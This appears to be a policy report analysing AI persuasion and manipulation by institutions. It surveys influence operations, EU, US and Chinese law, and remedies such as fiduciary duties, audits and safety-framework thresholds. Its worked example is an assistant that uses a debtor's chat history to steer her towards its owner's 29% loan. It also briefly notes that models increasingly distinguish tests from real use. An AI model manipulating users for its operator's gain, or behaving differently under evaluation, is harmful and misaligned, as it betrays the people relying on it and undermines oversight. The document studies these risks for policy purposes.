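Another reply is that adoption is recent, which accounts for some of the older failures. The operations in OpenAI's first report used 2024 models, mostly to write short posts, and GoLaxy's files include work from 2023. Ohlberg found in April 2026 that human operators still ran most Chinese commenting systems, with help from software. None of these cases tested what a current model could do in a ten-minute argument. But recent adoption is a poor explanation of the midterms, where the problem was that more than 98% of voters didn't answer the text. A more persuasive model would help only if it also wrote better opening messages.

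Reach appears to have limited most of these attempts. The Zurich bots posted in a forum where people were asking for counterarguments, and they seem to have been very persuasive. The China-linked accounts and the campaign chatbots approached people unprompted, and almost everyone ignored them, much as Simon had predicted.

On this view, Tadepalli's conclusion holds for campaigns and foreign agents but not for every institution. The essay sets aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, and its examples all involve persuaders who, unlike Grok's operator, had to find their own audience.

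A large campaign could measure its chatbot's effect fairly easily, at least on turnout, because American voter files record who voted. Suppose 1.7% of the people it texts reply, and a conversation makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to vote, about as large as the effect on signing petitions in the British experiments. The campaign would need to text about 340,000 randomly chosen voters, and leave another 340,000 alone, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

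## What existing law prohibits

Suppose a company runs a popular AI assistant and also sells loans. A user who owes €6,000 on her credit cards asks the assistant how to get her debts under control. The assistant has access to a year of her chats, which show that she has missed payments and panics about money late at night. Without stating anything false, it recommends its owner's loan at 29% a year and adds in one dull sentence that credit unions lend too. Over three years, the loan costs her about €3,050 in interest, compared with about €870 at the 9% a credit union would have charged her.

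Several laws could apply, depending on where she lives. They differ in what someone would have to prove, and much of the evidence is in the company's records.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has a short list of banned practices in its Article 5, and manipulation comes first. Under Article 5(1)(a), a company may not sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

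1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explain how regulators should interpret these conditions, though courts may interpret them differently.

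The loan recommendation is clearly not subliminal, since the guidelines' example of a subliminal technique is showing images too briefly to notice. It could be deceptive, because under the guidelines, as in consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. It could also be purposefully manipulative, a category for techniques that typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. One example in the guidelines is a system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages and causes significant harm.

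Despite the word "purposefully", the ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The guidelines say it can apply even when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The company therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that it trained the assistant to sell loans and never told it how. It would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

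The second condition requires more than a minor influence. According to the European Commission, people need to know the available options and their risks to make an informed decision, and the assistant barely mentioned the cheaper option. Regulators would normally assess how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is too tailored for an average to be useful, they may assess its effect on one particular person.

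The third condition is hard to show for the same reason as in the experiments: nobody can observe what this borrower would have done with honest advice. The persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 22.4% to 61.2%. If it put nobody off sponsored books, about 63% of the people who chose one with its help would otherwise have picked something else (38.8 ÷ 61.2). For the invented warranty, where the share of customers buying rose from 20% to 22%, the same calculation gives 9%. The guidelines call for a plausible causal link and accept evidence that a system is likely to have the effect. A large effect in the company's own A/B tests would probably be enough, but a small one would be much easier to dispute.

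Significant harm is the hardest condition to predict. The guidelines list severity, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected, but set no monetary threshold. An extra €2,180 could well be significant for someone who is already missing payments. Suppose instead that the assistant steered a million users to loans at 10% when they could have had 9%. Each would lose about €100, and the company would gain about €100 million. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the guidelines also require a material and significant effect on each individual. Steering that costs many people a little may be the most profitable kind, but on that reading it is probably outside the ban.

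### Exploiting a person's debts

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act fits the case better than point (a). It bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike point (a), it doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

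The European Commission says that even temporary over-indebtedness may count as such a situation. One of its examples is software that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. An assistant that uses a debtor's own account of her missed payments seems to be a more precise form of such targeting. A bank may still use information about a customer's finances to decide what to offer, provided it follows the relevant laws and designs the system to protect vulnerable people.

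The list of vulnerabilities is closed, so it covers the borrower's debts but not her habit of panicking at night. The guidelines also exclude loneliness, because anyone may experience it. A regulator could still use point (a) against a company that exploits loneliness or panic, but would have to prove both the manipulative technique and the impaired decision.

### Whether the ban misses individual weaknesses

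Critics raised this problem before the Act was final. The Commission's 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability, and only when the harm was physical or psychological. It would not have covered the loan, because the harm is financial.

*Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) argued that the draft misjudged what AI adds to manipulation. In its view, a machine-learning system is dangerous mainly because it can find weaknesses in an individual's judgement, which has little to do with flashing hidden images. The draft also treated only some groups as vulnerable, whereas software can find an exploitable weakness in a healthy, well-off adult of 40.

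The evidence on subliminal messages supports the first point. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a meta-analysis that found such messages had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, in *Regulating AI*, found no concrete evidence that AI had used subliminal techniques to manipulate anyone, though they thought software might make the techniques more effective by adjusting them to each person's perception.

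Legislators addressed much of this criticism. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, counts financial harm, and protects "a natural person" as well as a group. But it omits a person's "known or predicted personality traits", which the European Parliament's version of June 2023, quoted by Zhong and colleagues, had covered. That phrase would have brought many individual weaknesses under point (b).

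The case against broader wording is that it would catch ordinary advertising. The OECD essay proposes treating people as vulnerable if they differ from others on a measured psychological trait in a way that someone can exploit. Most people differ from the average on some trait. An iPhone advertisement written for extraverts, like the one Matz and colleagues tested, exploits such a difference, and few people would want to ban it. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission adds that targeting people by their brand of phone or how often they travel does not fall under point (b).

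This reply is weaker against the Parliament's phrase. If legislators had kept it, the iPhone advertisement would still have been legal unless it distorted behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. The harm condition protects ordinary advertising more than the closed list does. The reply is stronger against the essay's further proposal to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. That might prohibit the companion apps that use guilt to delay a goodbye, but also any absorbing television series. A longer list of traits would also make it harder for companies to know in advance what is legal.

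For now the gap may matter less than Cohen feared, given how little tailoring has added to persuasion in experiments so far.

### Who enforces the ban

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. If the company in the example developed its own model, the AI Office would handle the case. If it used another developer's model, a national authority probably would.

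An amendment to the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2026 lets the AI Office order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it, keep relevant data, and let inspectors examine records on its premises. The Office could therefore obtain the system prompt, the notes stored about the borrower and the results of A/B tests. Anyone can complain to the authorities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act doesn't itself award the borrower any compensation.

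The amendment did not change the wording on manipulation. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment's new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and have applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Commission reviewed the bans in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published in May 2026. Most of the EU governments consulted saw no need to change the bans, partly because nobody had experience of using them yet. The Commission thought the bans already covered the worst dark patterns (interfaces designed to trick or pressure people). It promised to monitor companion chatbots and how countries interpret "significant financial harm", which could decide the loan case.

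The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the combined conditions as a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. The European Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because the fines are large. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's covert influence operation run for those purposes would be exempt.

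Since August 2026 the Act has also required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The borrower already knows this, but she doesn't know that the assistant is selling something, and the rule doesn't require it to tell her.

### The code of practice for large models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can power many different products. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

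The code names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always consider, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, and cyberattacks. It describes the risk as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The description emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

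A signatory has to work out how its model could cause such harm, test the model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if the risk is higher. It reports this to the AI Office. If a developer breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the AI Office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", so most disputes will probably begin with those discussions.

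The code would do little for the borrower, because it concerns a model's risks to society, and she is one customer of one lender. The lender's bias might also come from a system prompt written after the developer finished testing the model. The code is more relevant to a model that could covertly influence millions of voters.

Its value also depends on which tests developers choose. Counting manipulative tactics is quick, but Google DeepMind's experiments showed that it is a poor guide to their effect. Randomised experiments on people are slower and more expensive, and a developer would have to repeat them after each update.

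### Other European laws

Older European laws cover some of what the AI Act misses.

| Law | Does it cover the loan? | What someone must show | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | A misleading or aggressive practice that is likely to change an average consumer's decision | Consumer authorities, consumer groups, customers |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, if the assistant used her personal data | Unfair or unexplained use of the data, or no legal basis for using it | Data protection authorities, the person herself |
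| Digital Services Act | Only if the assistant is part of an online platform | An interface that deceives or manipulates its users | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest platforms |
| Regulation on political advertising | No | Targeting without explicit consent, or profiling based on sensitive data | National authorities |

Consumer law is probably a borrower's best protection. It doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover an assistant that costs a million people €100 each. A regulator also doesn't have to prove that any particular customer changed her mind. But the law applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it doesn't cover an assistant that covertly argues for a tax policy.

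A newer directive on consumer credit, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to check, in the customer's interest, whether the customer can afford a loan. Lenders must also tell customers when they have used automated processing of personal data to personalise an offer. Neither rule requires an assistant to mention a cheaper lender.

The GDPR gives the borrower an absolute right to stop a company from using her data for direct marketing. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities treat dark patterns and nudging as breaches of the law's fairness principle if they lead people to make choices that weaken the protection of their data. However, the GDPR's extra protection for data on subjects such as health, religion and political opinions doesn't cover debt. The GDPR also regulates only the use of personal data, so it would offer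 little help if the assistant recommended its owner's loan to everyone who asked about borrowing, without using their personal data.

The Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns applies only where consumer law and the GDPR don't already cover the practice, so it has a small role in a case about loans. The Act's requirement that the largest platforms assess risks arising from their algorithms may prove more useful. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok. That case concerns what the chatbot produced, not whether it influenced its users.

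If a party that promises debt relief paid for the assistant to tell the borrower to vote for it, the message would be a political advertisement under EU rules. It would have to be labelled, and could target her only with data that she had provided herself and explicitly agreed to have used for that purpose. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, when these rules took effect. The rules are harder to apply if nobody paid and the company simply prefers that party. The definition of a political advertisement can include unpaid messages designed to influence a vote, but a regulator would have to show that a slant in the assistant's ordinary answers was such a message.

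### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, including by omission, about something that matters to her decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Deception is probably the easier claim, because the company would argue that the borrower could have avoided the injury by comparing interest rates.

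In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with LendEDU, a website that called its rankings of student loans objective while, according to the agency, lenders could pay for a better position. In 2022 the FTC acted against Credit Karma for telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, when almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The company's A/B tests had shown that more people clicked on "pre-approved" than on a claim that they had "excellent" odds. Those tests helped the FTC make its case, and a company's tests of its AI assistant might do the same in a future case.

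Both companies had made claims that the FTC could call false. The borrower's assistant made no such claim, unless presenting itself as a neutral adviser counts as one. A notice reading "we may recommend our own products" would further weaken the FTC's case, even though labels did little to protect people in the e-book experiment.

In consumer finance, Congress also banned "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on a company to act in her interests. This fits the borrower's situation well, and a practice can be abusive even if the company says nothing false. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces the ban, and state attorneys general can bring some cases too, but in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff. Customers can't sue under either federal law, though many states have consumer laws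 that let them sue.

State laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than persuasion. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision. New York's law also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and a general assistant that gives advice on loans might not count as a companion either.

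A narrower Utah law comes closer to the problem by prohibiting mental health chatbots from using what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements, apart from referrals to professional help. If the borrower had told such a chatbot about her panic, the company could not have used this to sell her a loan. But the law doesn't cover general assistants, which are where most people disclose such things.

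### How free speech limits American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes broader bans difficult. It doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the FTC's cases are fairly safe from constitutional challenge. But a state that restricts accurate advertising must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. Vermont worried that the pitches were too effective, but the Court answered that a state may not restrict speech because it persuades. A general ban on using personal data to make truthful advertising more persuasive would face the same objection, though a state could defend a narrower law by showing that it protects privacy or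 prevents deception.

Political speech has even stronger protection, and consumer law doesn't cover it. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on AI-generated election material, even though the law targeted deception. A company whose assistant covertly argued for a candidate, using only true statements, would probably break no general federal law on manipulation. It might have to report the help as campaign spending if it had coordinated with the candidate.

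Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage of a case that the chatbot's output was speech. The case concerned a teenager who killed himself after using Character.ai, and the parties later settled. Even if a model has no right to speak, a company that writes a slant into a system prompt can argue that the opinion is its own, and users can claim a right to hear it.

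### China

China's rules are broader on paper. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. They cover systems that generate text as well as those that rank it. The borrower's case might fall under this ban, even without proof of significant harm. The fines are tiny by European standards, at up to 100,000 yuan (about €12,000), though the authorities can put pressure on companies in other ways. China's privacy law also requires companies that use automated marketing to offer people either marketing that isn't based on their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

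In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would prohibit providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, and from making dependence a design goal. Users who stayed for more than two hours would get a reminder to pause.

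This wording would cover weaknesses that the European list leaves out, such as the borrower's late-night panic, but only if her assistant behaved like a companion. An "unreasonable decision" could also mean almost anything, which gives officials a lot of discretion. The Chinese rules restrain companies much more than the state. Regulations from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese law requires a political slant even as it limits commercial steering.

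## Proposals for limiting manipulation by institutions

Under most existing laws, a borrower who sued a company over its AI assistant would have to show that the assistant had deceived her, exploited her or done her serious harm. If the company owed her a duty of loyalty, she would only have to show that it had put its own interests ahead of hers.

### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. Patients and clients tell them private things and can't easily judge the advice they get. In 2016 the American legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that people depend on companies like Facebook and Google in much the same way, and that the law should treat those companies as "information fiduciaries". The companies could still sell advertising, but couldn't use what they knew about people to betray their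 trust. Balkin also thought this duty could survive the free-speech objections that defeat other American laws, because courts already allow limits on what professionals do with their clients' information.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users if shareholders profit when users stay longer and click on more advertisements. Balkin replied that shareholders have no right to demand that directors break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first, just as pollution laws do. That seems right. But Khan and Pozen also argued that a duty that allowed targeted advertising would change little, and might distract legislators from breaking up the largest companies. Balkin's reply doesn't answer this second objection, and the duty's effect would depend on what it forbade.

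The comparison with doctors fits an AI assistant better than a social network, because people describe their problems to an assistant and ask what to do. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a stricter duty that would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) points out that chatbots have no fiduciary obligations, and wants laws that require AI agents to act in their users' best interests.

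Under a rule like this, the company could still know about the borrower's missed payments, but it would have to use that knowledge to help her. Recommending a loan at 29% when she could get one at 9% would breach the duty even if nobody could prove what she would otherwise have chosen. The experiments on hidden steering support such a duty because most participants did not notice that an assistant was biased and so could not have protected themselves.

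Loyalty is harder to define when people disagree about what is good for someone. A court can compare two interest rates, but it can't decide which tariff policy serves a voter best. A legislature could avoid this problem by asking only whether the operator had made the assistant pursue the operator's own aims. That test would cover a hidden instruction to argue for a tax policy, but not a slant the developer introduced by accident.

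### Intimate conversations and paid recommendations

A law could ban the uses of data that most often conflict with loyalty, instead of leaving loyalty to be judged case by case. Radsch wants outright bans on some commercial data collection, and a right not to be nudged towards behaviour that serves a company's ends. Utah has a narrow ban of this kind, on using conversations with mental health chatbots to choose advertisements. A broader ban would cover anything people tell an assistant about their health, debts or relationships. Many users would probably welcome it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

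Such a ban would weaken the institution's user model, but experiments on tailored messages suggest that this might make its arguments only slightly less persuasive. The case for the ban is stronger when a company uses the data to choose whom to approach and when. Someone who has just said that she missed a payment is a likely customer for an expensive loan, whatever the wording of the offer. The tailoring experiments did not test that kind of targeting. The ban would have to restrict how companies use the information without stopping them from storing it, because an assistant needs to know about a user's debts to help with them.

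Another rule could keep paid promotion out of chatbots' advice. OpenAI already promises that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, and a law could require the same of every chatbot provider. In the e-book experiment, listing sponsored books first had little effect unless the chatbot also argued for them. A rule that allowed paid placement but banned chatbots from arguing for sponsored products would have removed nearly 90% of the persuasive chatbot's effect.

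Britain tried something similar for financial advice when it banned most commissions to advisers at the end of 2012. A review for the regulator found that sales of products that had paid high commissions then fell. But clients had to pay fees instead, and people with small savings found it harder to get advice. Companies could similarly object that advertising pays for free assistants, but the objection is weaker here because they could still show labelled advertisements beside the answer. The rule would also need to cover companies that promote their own products, like the borrower's lender, because nobody pays them for the recommendation.

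Regulators could also limit how fast an AI replies and how long its messages are. AI lost its advantage over champion debaters when it was held to human speed and message length. Applying these limits to all assistants would make them much less useful for other tasks, so they seem practical only for chatbots whose declared purpose is to persuade, such as those of a political campaign.

### Keeping behavioural science out of training data

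In the Noema essay *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes "datarails", a legal list of material that developers may not use to train models. The list would start with neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on framing, loss aversion, anchoring and herd behaviour. Developers would have to document how they had excluded this material and hand over random samples of their training data for inspection. Governments could also try to trick models into revealing banned knowledge, and pay outside hackers who succeeded.

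Filtering a model's training data is meant to reduce the institution's advantage in skill. Skladany argues that a developer can check the data once, before training, whereas a developer who filters the model's replies has to anticipate every new trick. Some evidence suggests that filtering training data works for other kinds of knowledge. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on the subject, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

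A ban on training models on psychology research has a serious weakness as a safeguard against manipulation, because a company could describe loss aversion to its assistant in one line of the system prompt. It might not need to, since giving an assistant a list of manipulation strategies didn't make it better at steering people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. The most persuasive chatbots in the political experiments mainly supplied facts, which the ban wouldn't cover. Models can also learn to flatter from users' ratings and pick up sales talk from novels, advertisements and old forum posts.

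Skladany accepts that models might infer human weaknesses from ordinary text, but replies that developers should still act now. That reply is inadequate because the ban would have drawbacks. A model trained on little material about manipulation might also be worse at warning people about it, and students, doctors and honest advertisers have good reasons to ask about psychology. Skladany would allow exceptions for medicine, public health and specialised educational tools, but on the present evidence, datarails would probably limit what users can learn more than they would limit companies' ability to persuade.

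### Labels and disclosure

Requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI is a much milder measure, and legislators like it because it restricts nobody's speech. The evidence that it works is weak. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans short AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

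Participants probably judged the arguments on their merits, which is reasonable if the arguments are good. The label identified what had written the text, but the borrower would need to know who profits if she believes the text.

Naming the sponsor comes closer to what she needs, but in the e-book experiment "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose. Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close and were paid more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

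Labels on sponsored recommendations are worth requiring even if most customers ignore them, because regulators and journalists can count these recommendations only if they are marked. A labelling requirement also makes it easier to prove deception when a company omits the label. But neither benefit is a reason to rely on labels to protect borrowers.

### Published system prompts and outside audits

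Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" incident. A law could require every large operator to do the same. In the eight-week experiment, users barely noticed the passing mentions of basic income, but anyone could have found the instruction behind them if the system prompt had been published.

Operators could comply with a requirement to publish their prompts and move the slant elsewhere, for instance into post-training, the notes a system stores about a user or the ranking of search results. Outsiders would also have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. Publication would still make it riskier to steer users through the prompt, which is the easiest method, and a regulator could prove that a company had published a false one.

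Audits could detect a slant whatever its source. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief from a technology ethics centre in Prague, recommends "sockpuppet" audits, in which researchers create fake users and record what a platform shows them. Researchers used this method on TikTok and found that minors could still receive highly personalised commercial content that fell outside the legal definition of advertising. To audit an AI assistant, a researcher could give one fake user months of chats about missed payments and another a history of chats without money problems, then ask for advice on borrowing from both accounts. This would help detect slants that depend on memory, which tests on new accounts miss.

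The Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of the largest platforms and gives approved researchers a right to access their data. CETEP describes problems with both. Auditors use different methods on different platforms, and an audit on a single date misses later changes to a platform's systems. Researchers wait a long time for approval, and some platforms delay or block them even after they get it. The brief proposes binding deadlines, penalties for platforms that don't cooperate, and shared public infrastructure for audits. It would also count participation in an EU-funded project as proof that an organisation does research. Its authors work on such a project and would benefit from this change, but the delays are a real obstacle.

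Platforms can reasonably object that giving researchers access to private chats creates a privacy risk. Researchers can avoid that problem by testing assistants with fake users, but platforms often block these as bots, and the results soon go out of date. Such tests also show only what an assistant recommends. To learn whether people follow the advice, researchers would need the results of the company's own experiments.

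### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Some developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The leading companies disagree about whether these frameworks should cover manipulation.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change considerably.

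Early tests show whether a model is getting close to the threshold. If it reaches the threshold, staff develop safeguards such as monitoring, further safety training and checks on who is using the model. They then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body must approve before public release. That body may consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The framework also recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model, because manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself in other ways.

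OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. In its original framework, from December 2023, it tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, the highest grade the framework allowed for a released model.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, not even listing it among the "research categories" for less developed risks. The blogger thezvi, who had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version, complained about the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI explained that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. It now focuses the framework on harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves lesser harms to its other safeguards.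 Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research. The company leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

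| | Threshold for manipulation | How the company otherwise addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes, exploratory | Experiments on people |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None; dropped from the earlier framework | Usage rules and other safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Usage policy and research on social effects |

OpenAI's decision has some logic, since no experiment so far suggests that persuasion by a chatbot could do harm on the scale its framework now requires. But a company that stops grading models for persuasiveness may not notice if they become capable of such harm, and outsiders lose a public record of the trend. All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which requires them to consider harmful manipulation, so they may differ less in Europe than their own frameworks do.

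However, a threshold would do little about the institutions in this report's examples. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse by "threat actors", and the company believes that ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions are enough for its own staff. An assistant that nudges a million people towards slightly worse loans would fall far short of causing severe harm. A test of the model alone also would not measure much of the assistant's influence, which would come from its users' trust, its memory and its system prompt. Anthropic goes a little further on misuse by insiders, recommending that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent even their chief executives from bypassing the usage policy. But this recommendation concerns catastrophes and is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone.

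Companies also judge their own results. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that testing is getting harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Thresholds do, however, give companies a reason to measure manipulation at all. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its experiments with more than 10,000 people as part of the same effort, and they are among the best evidence available on the subject.

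### Collective claims and wider definitions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes that courts accept collective claims based on population-level evidence when nobody can prove what caused a particular person's decision. This would make it easier for people to sue and reduce the advantage a company gets from holding all the records.

In a hypothetical case, a company's own tests show that 10% of borrowers choose its loan after neutral advice and 25% choose it after slanted advice. If the slanted advice deterred no one who would otherwise have taken the loan, 60% of the borrowers who took it after that advice (15 ÷ 25) would have chosen a cheaper alternative after neutral advice. No one can identify which borrowers these are, but if each loan cost €2,180 more than the alternative, a court could award everyone who took it after slanted advice 60% of the difference,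 or about €1,310.

Courts have occasionally done something similar. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share, because the women couldn't show which company had made the pills.

This method pays some people who lost nothing and undercompensates the rest, but the company's total bill equals the total harm, which is what matters for deterrence. A company might stop running tests that could be used against it, so the proposal works best combined with data access for independent researchers, which the CFG also recommends. The proposal would suit purchases much better than politics, because the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion was barely detectable in an experiment with thousands of people, and a changed opinion has no obvious monetary value.

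CETEP proposes extending the legal definition of manipulation to "careless influence", meaning influence used to pursue a goal without regard for whether it gives people reasons. This resembles Klenk's account of negligent manipulators. The definition would cover a company that trains its assistant on sales figures and never checks how the assistant makes sales. CETEP argues that the AI Act leaves a gap by focusing on purposeful manipulation. The gap is narrower than the brief implies, because the European Commission's guidelines already apply the Act's ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it.

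Like the broader wordings proposed for the AI Act, this definition would cover ordinary advertising, such as a poster of happy people drinking beer. Legislators could limit it to systems presented as advisers, whose users expect reasons. The definition would then exclude the poster but still cover the borrower's assistant.

The European Commission has promised a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on practices such as dark patterns and addictive design. In July 2026 CETEP expected the proposal by the end of the year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year.

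The CFG wants the act to treat everyone as vulnerable to some degree, depending on their age, mental health, circumstances and how long they have been exposed. The borrower's late-night panic, which the AI Act's closed list leaves out, would then count as a vulnerability. The experiments partly support this view, since neither expertise nor a warning reliably protected people from a biased assistant. But if everyone is vulnerable, a company can't easily tell which customers it must treat with extra care. Rules tied to situations would be clearer, such as a ban on offering credit in a conversation where someone has just described missing a payment.

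### Concentrated ownership

Radsch and the CFG trace manipulation to the small number of companies that control AI. Radsch argues that because these companies own the devices, cloud services and data, and set the defaults, they can add assistants to products that people can't easily stop using. Khan and Pozen preferred structural reform to loyalty duties for similar reasons.

One remedy would be to forbid a company that runs a popular assistant from selling products such as loans or laptops through it, which would remove its motive to favour its own products. Another would be to let users take their stored memories to a competitor. That looks feasible, since Velez and colleagues let participants bring a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used. Switching would then be easier, so an operator would risk losing more users by giving bad advice.

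More competition doesn't guarantee honest advice. Companion apps compete, and several still use guilt to keep users talking when they try to leave. If Hanson and Kysar are right, competition can even force honest firms to copy dishonest ones. Separating the assistant from the lender addresses this problem better than adding more assistants, but the lender could then pay the assistant's provider for recommendations. Structural reform would still need a rule against such payments.

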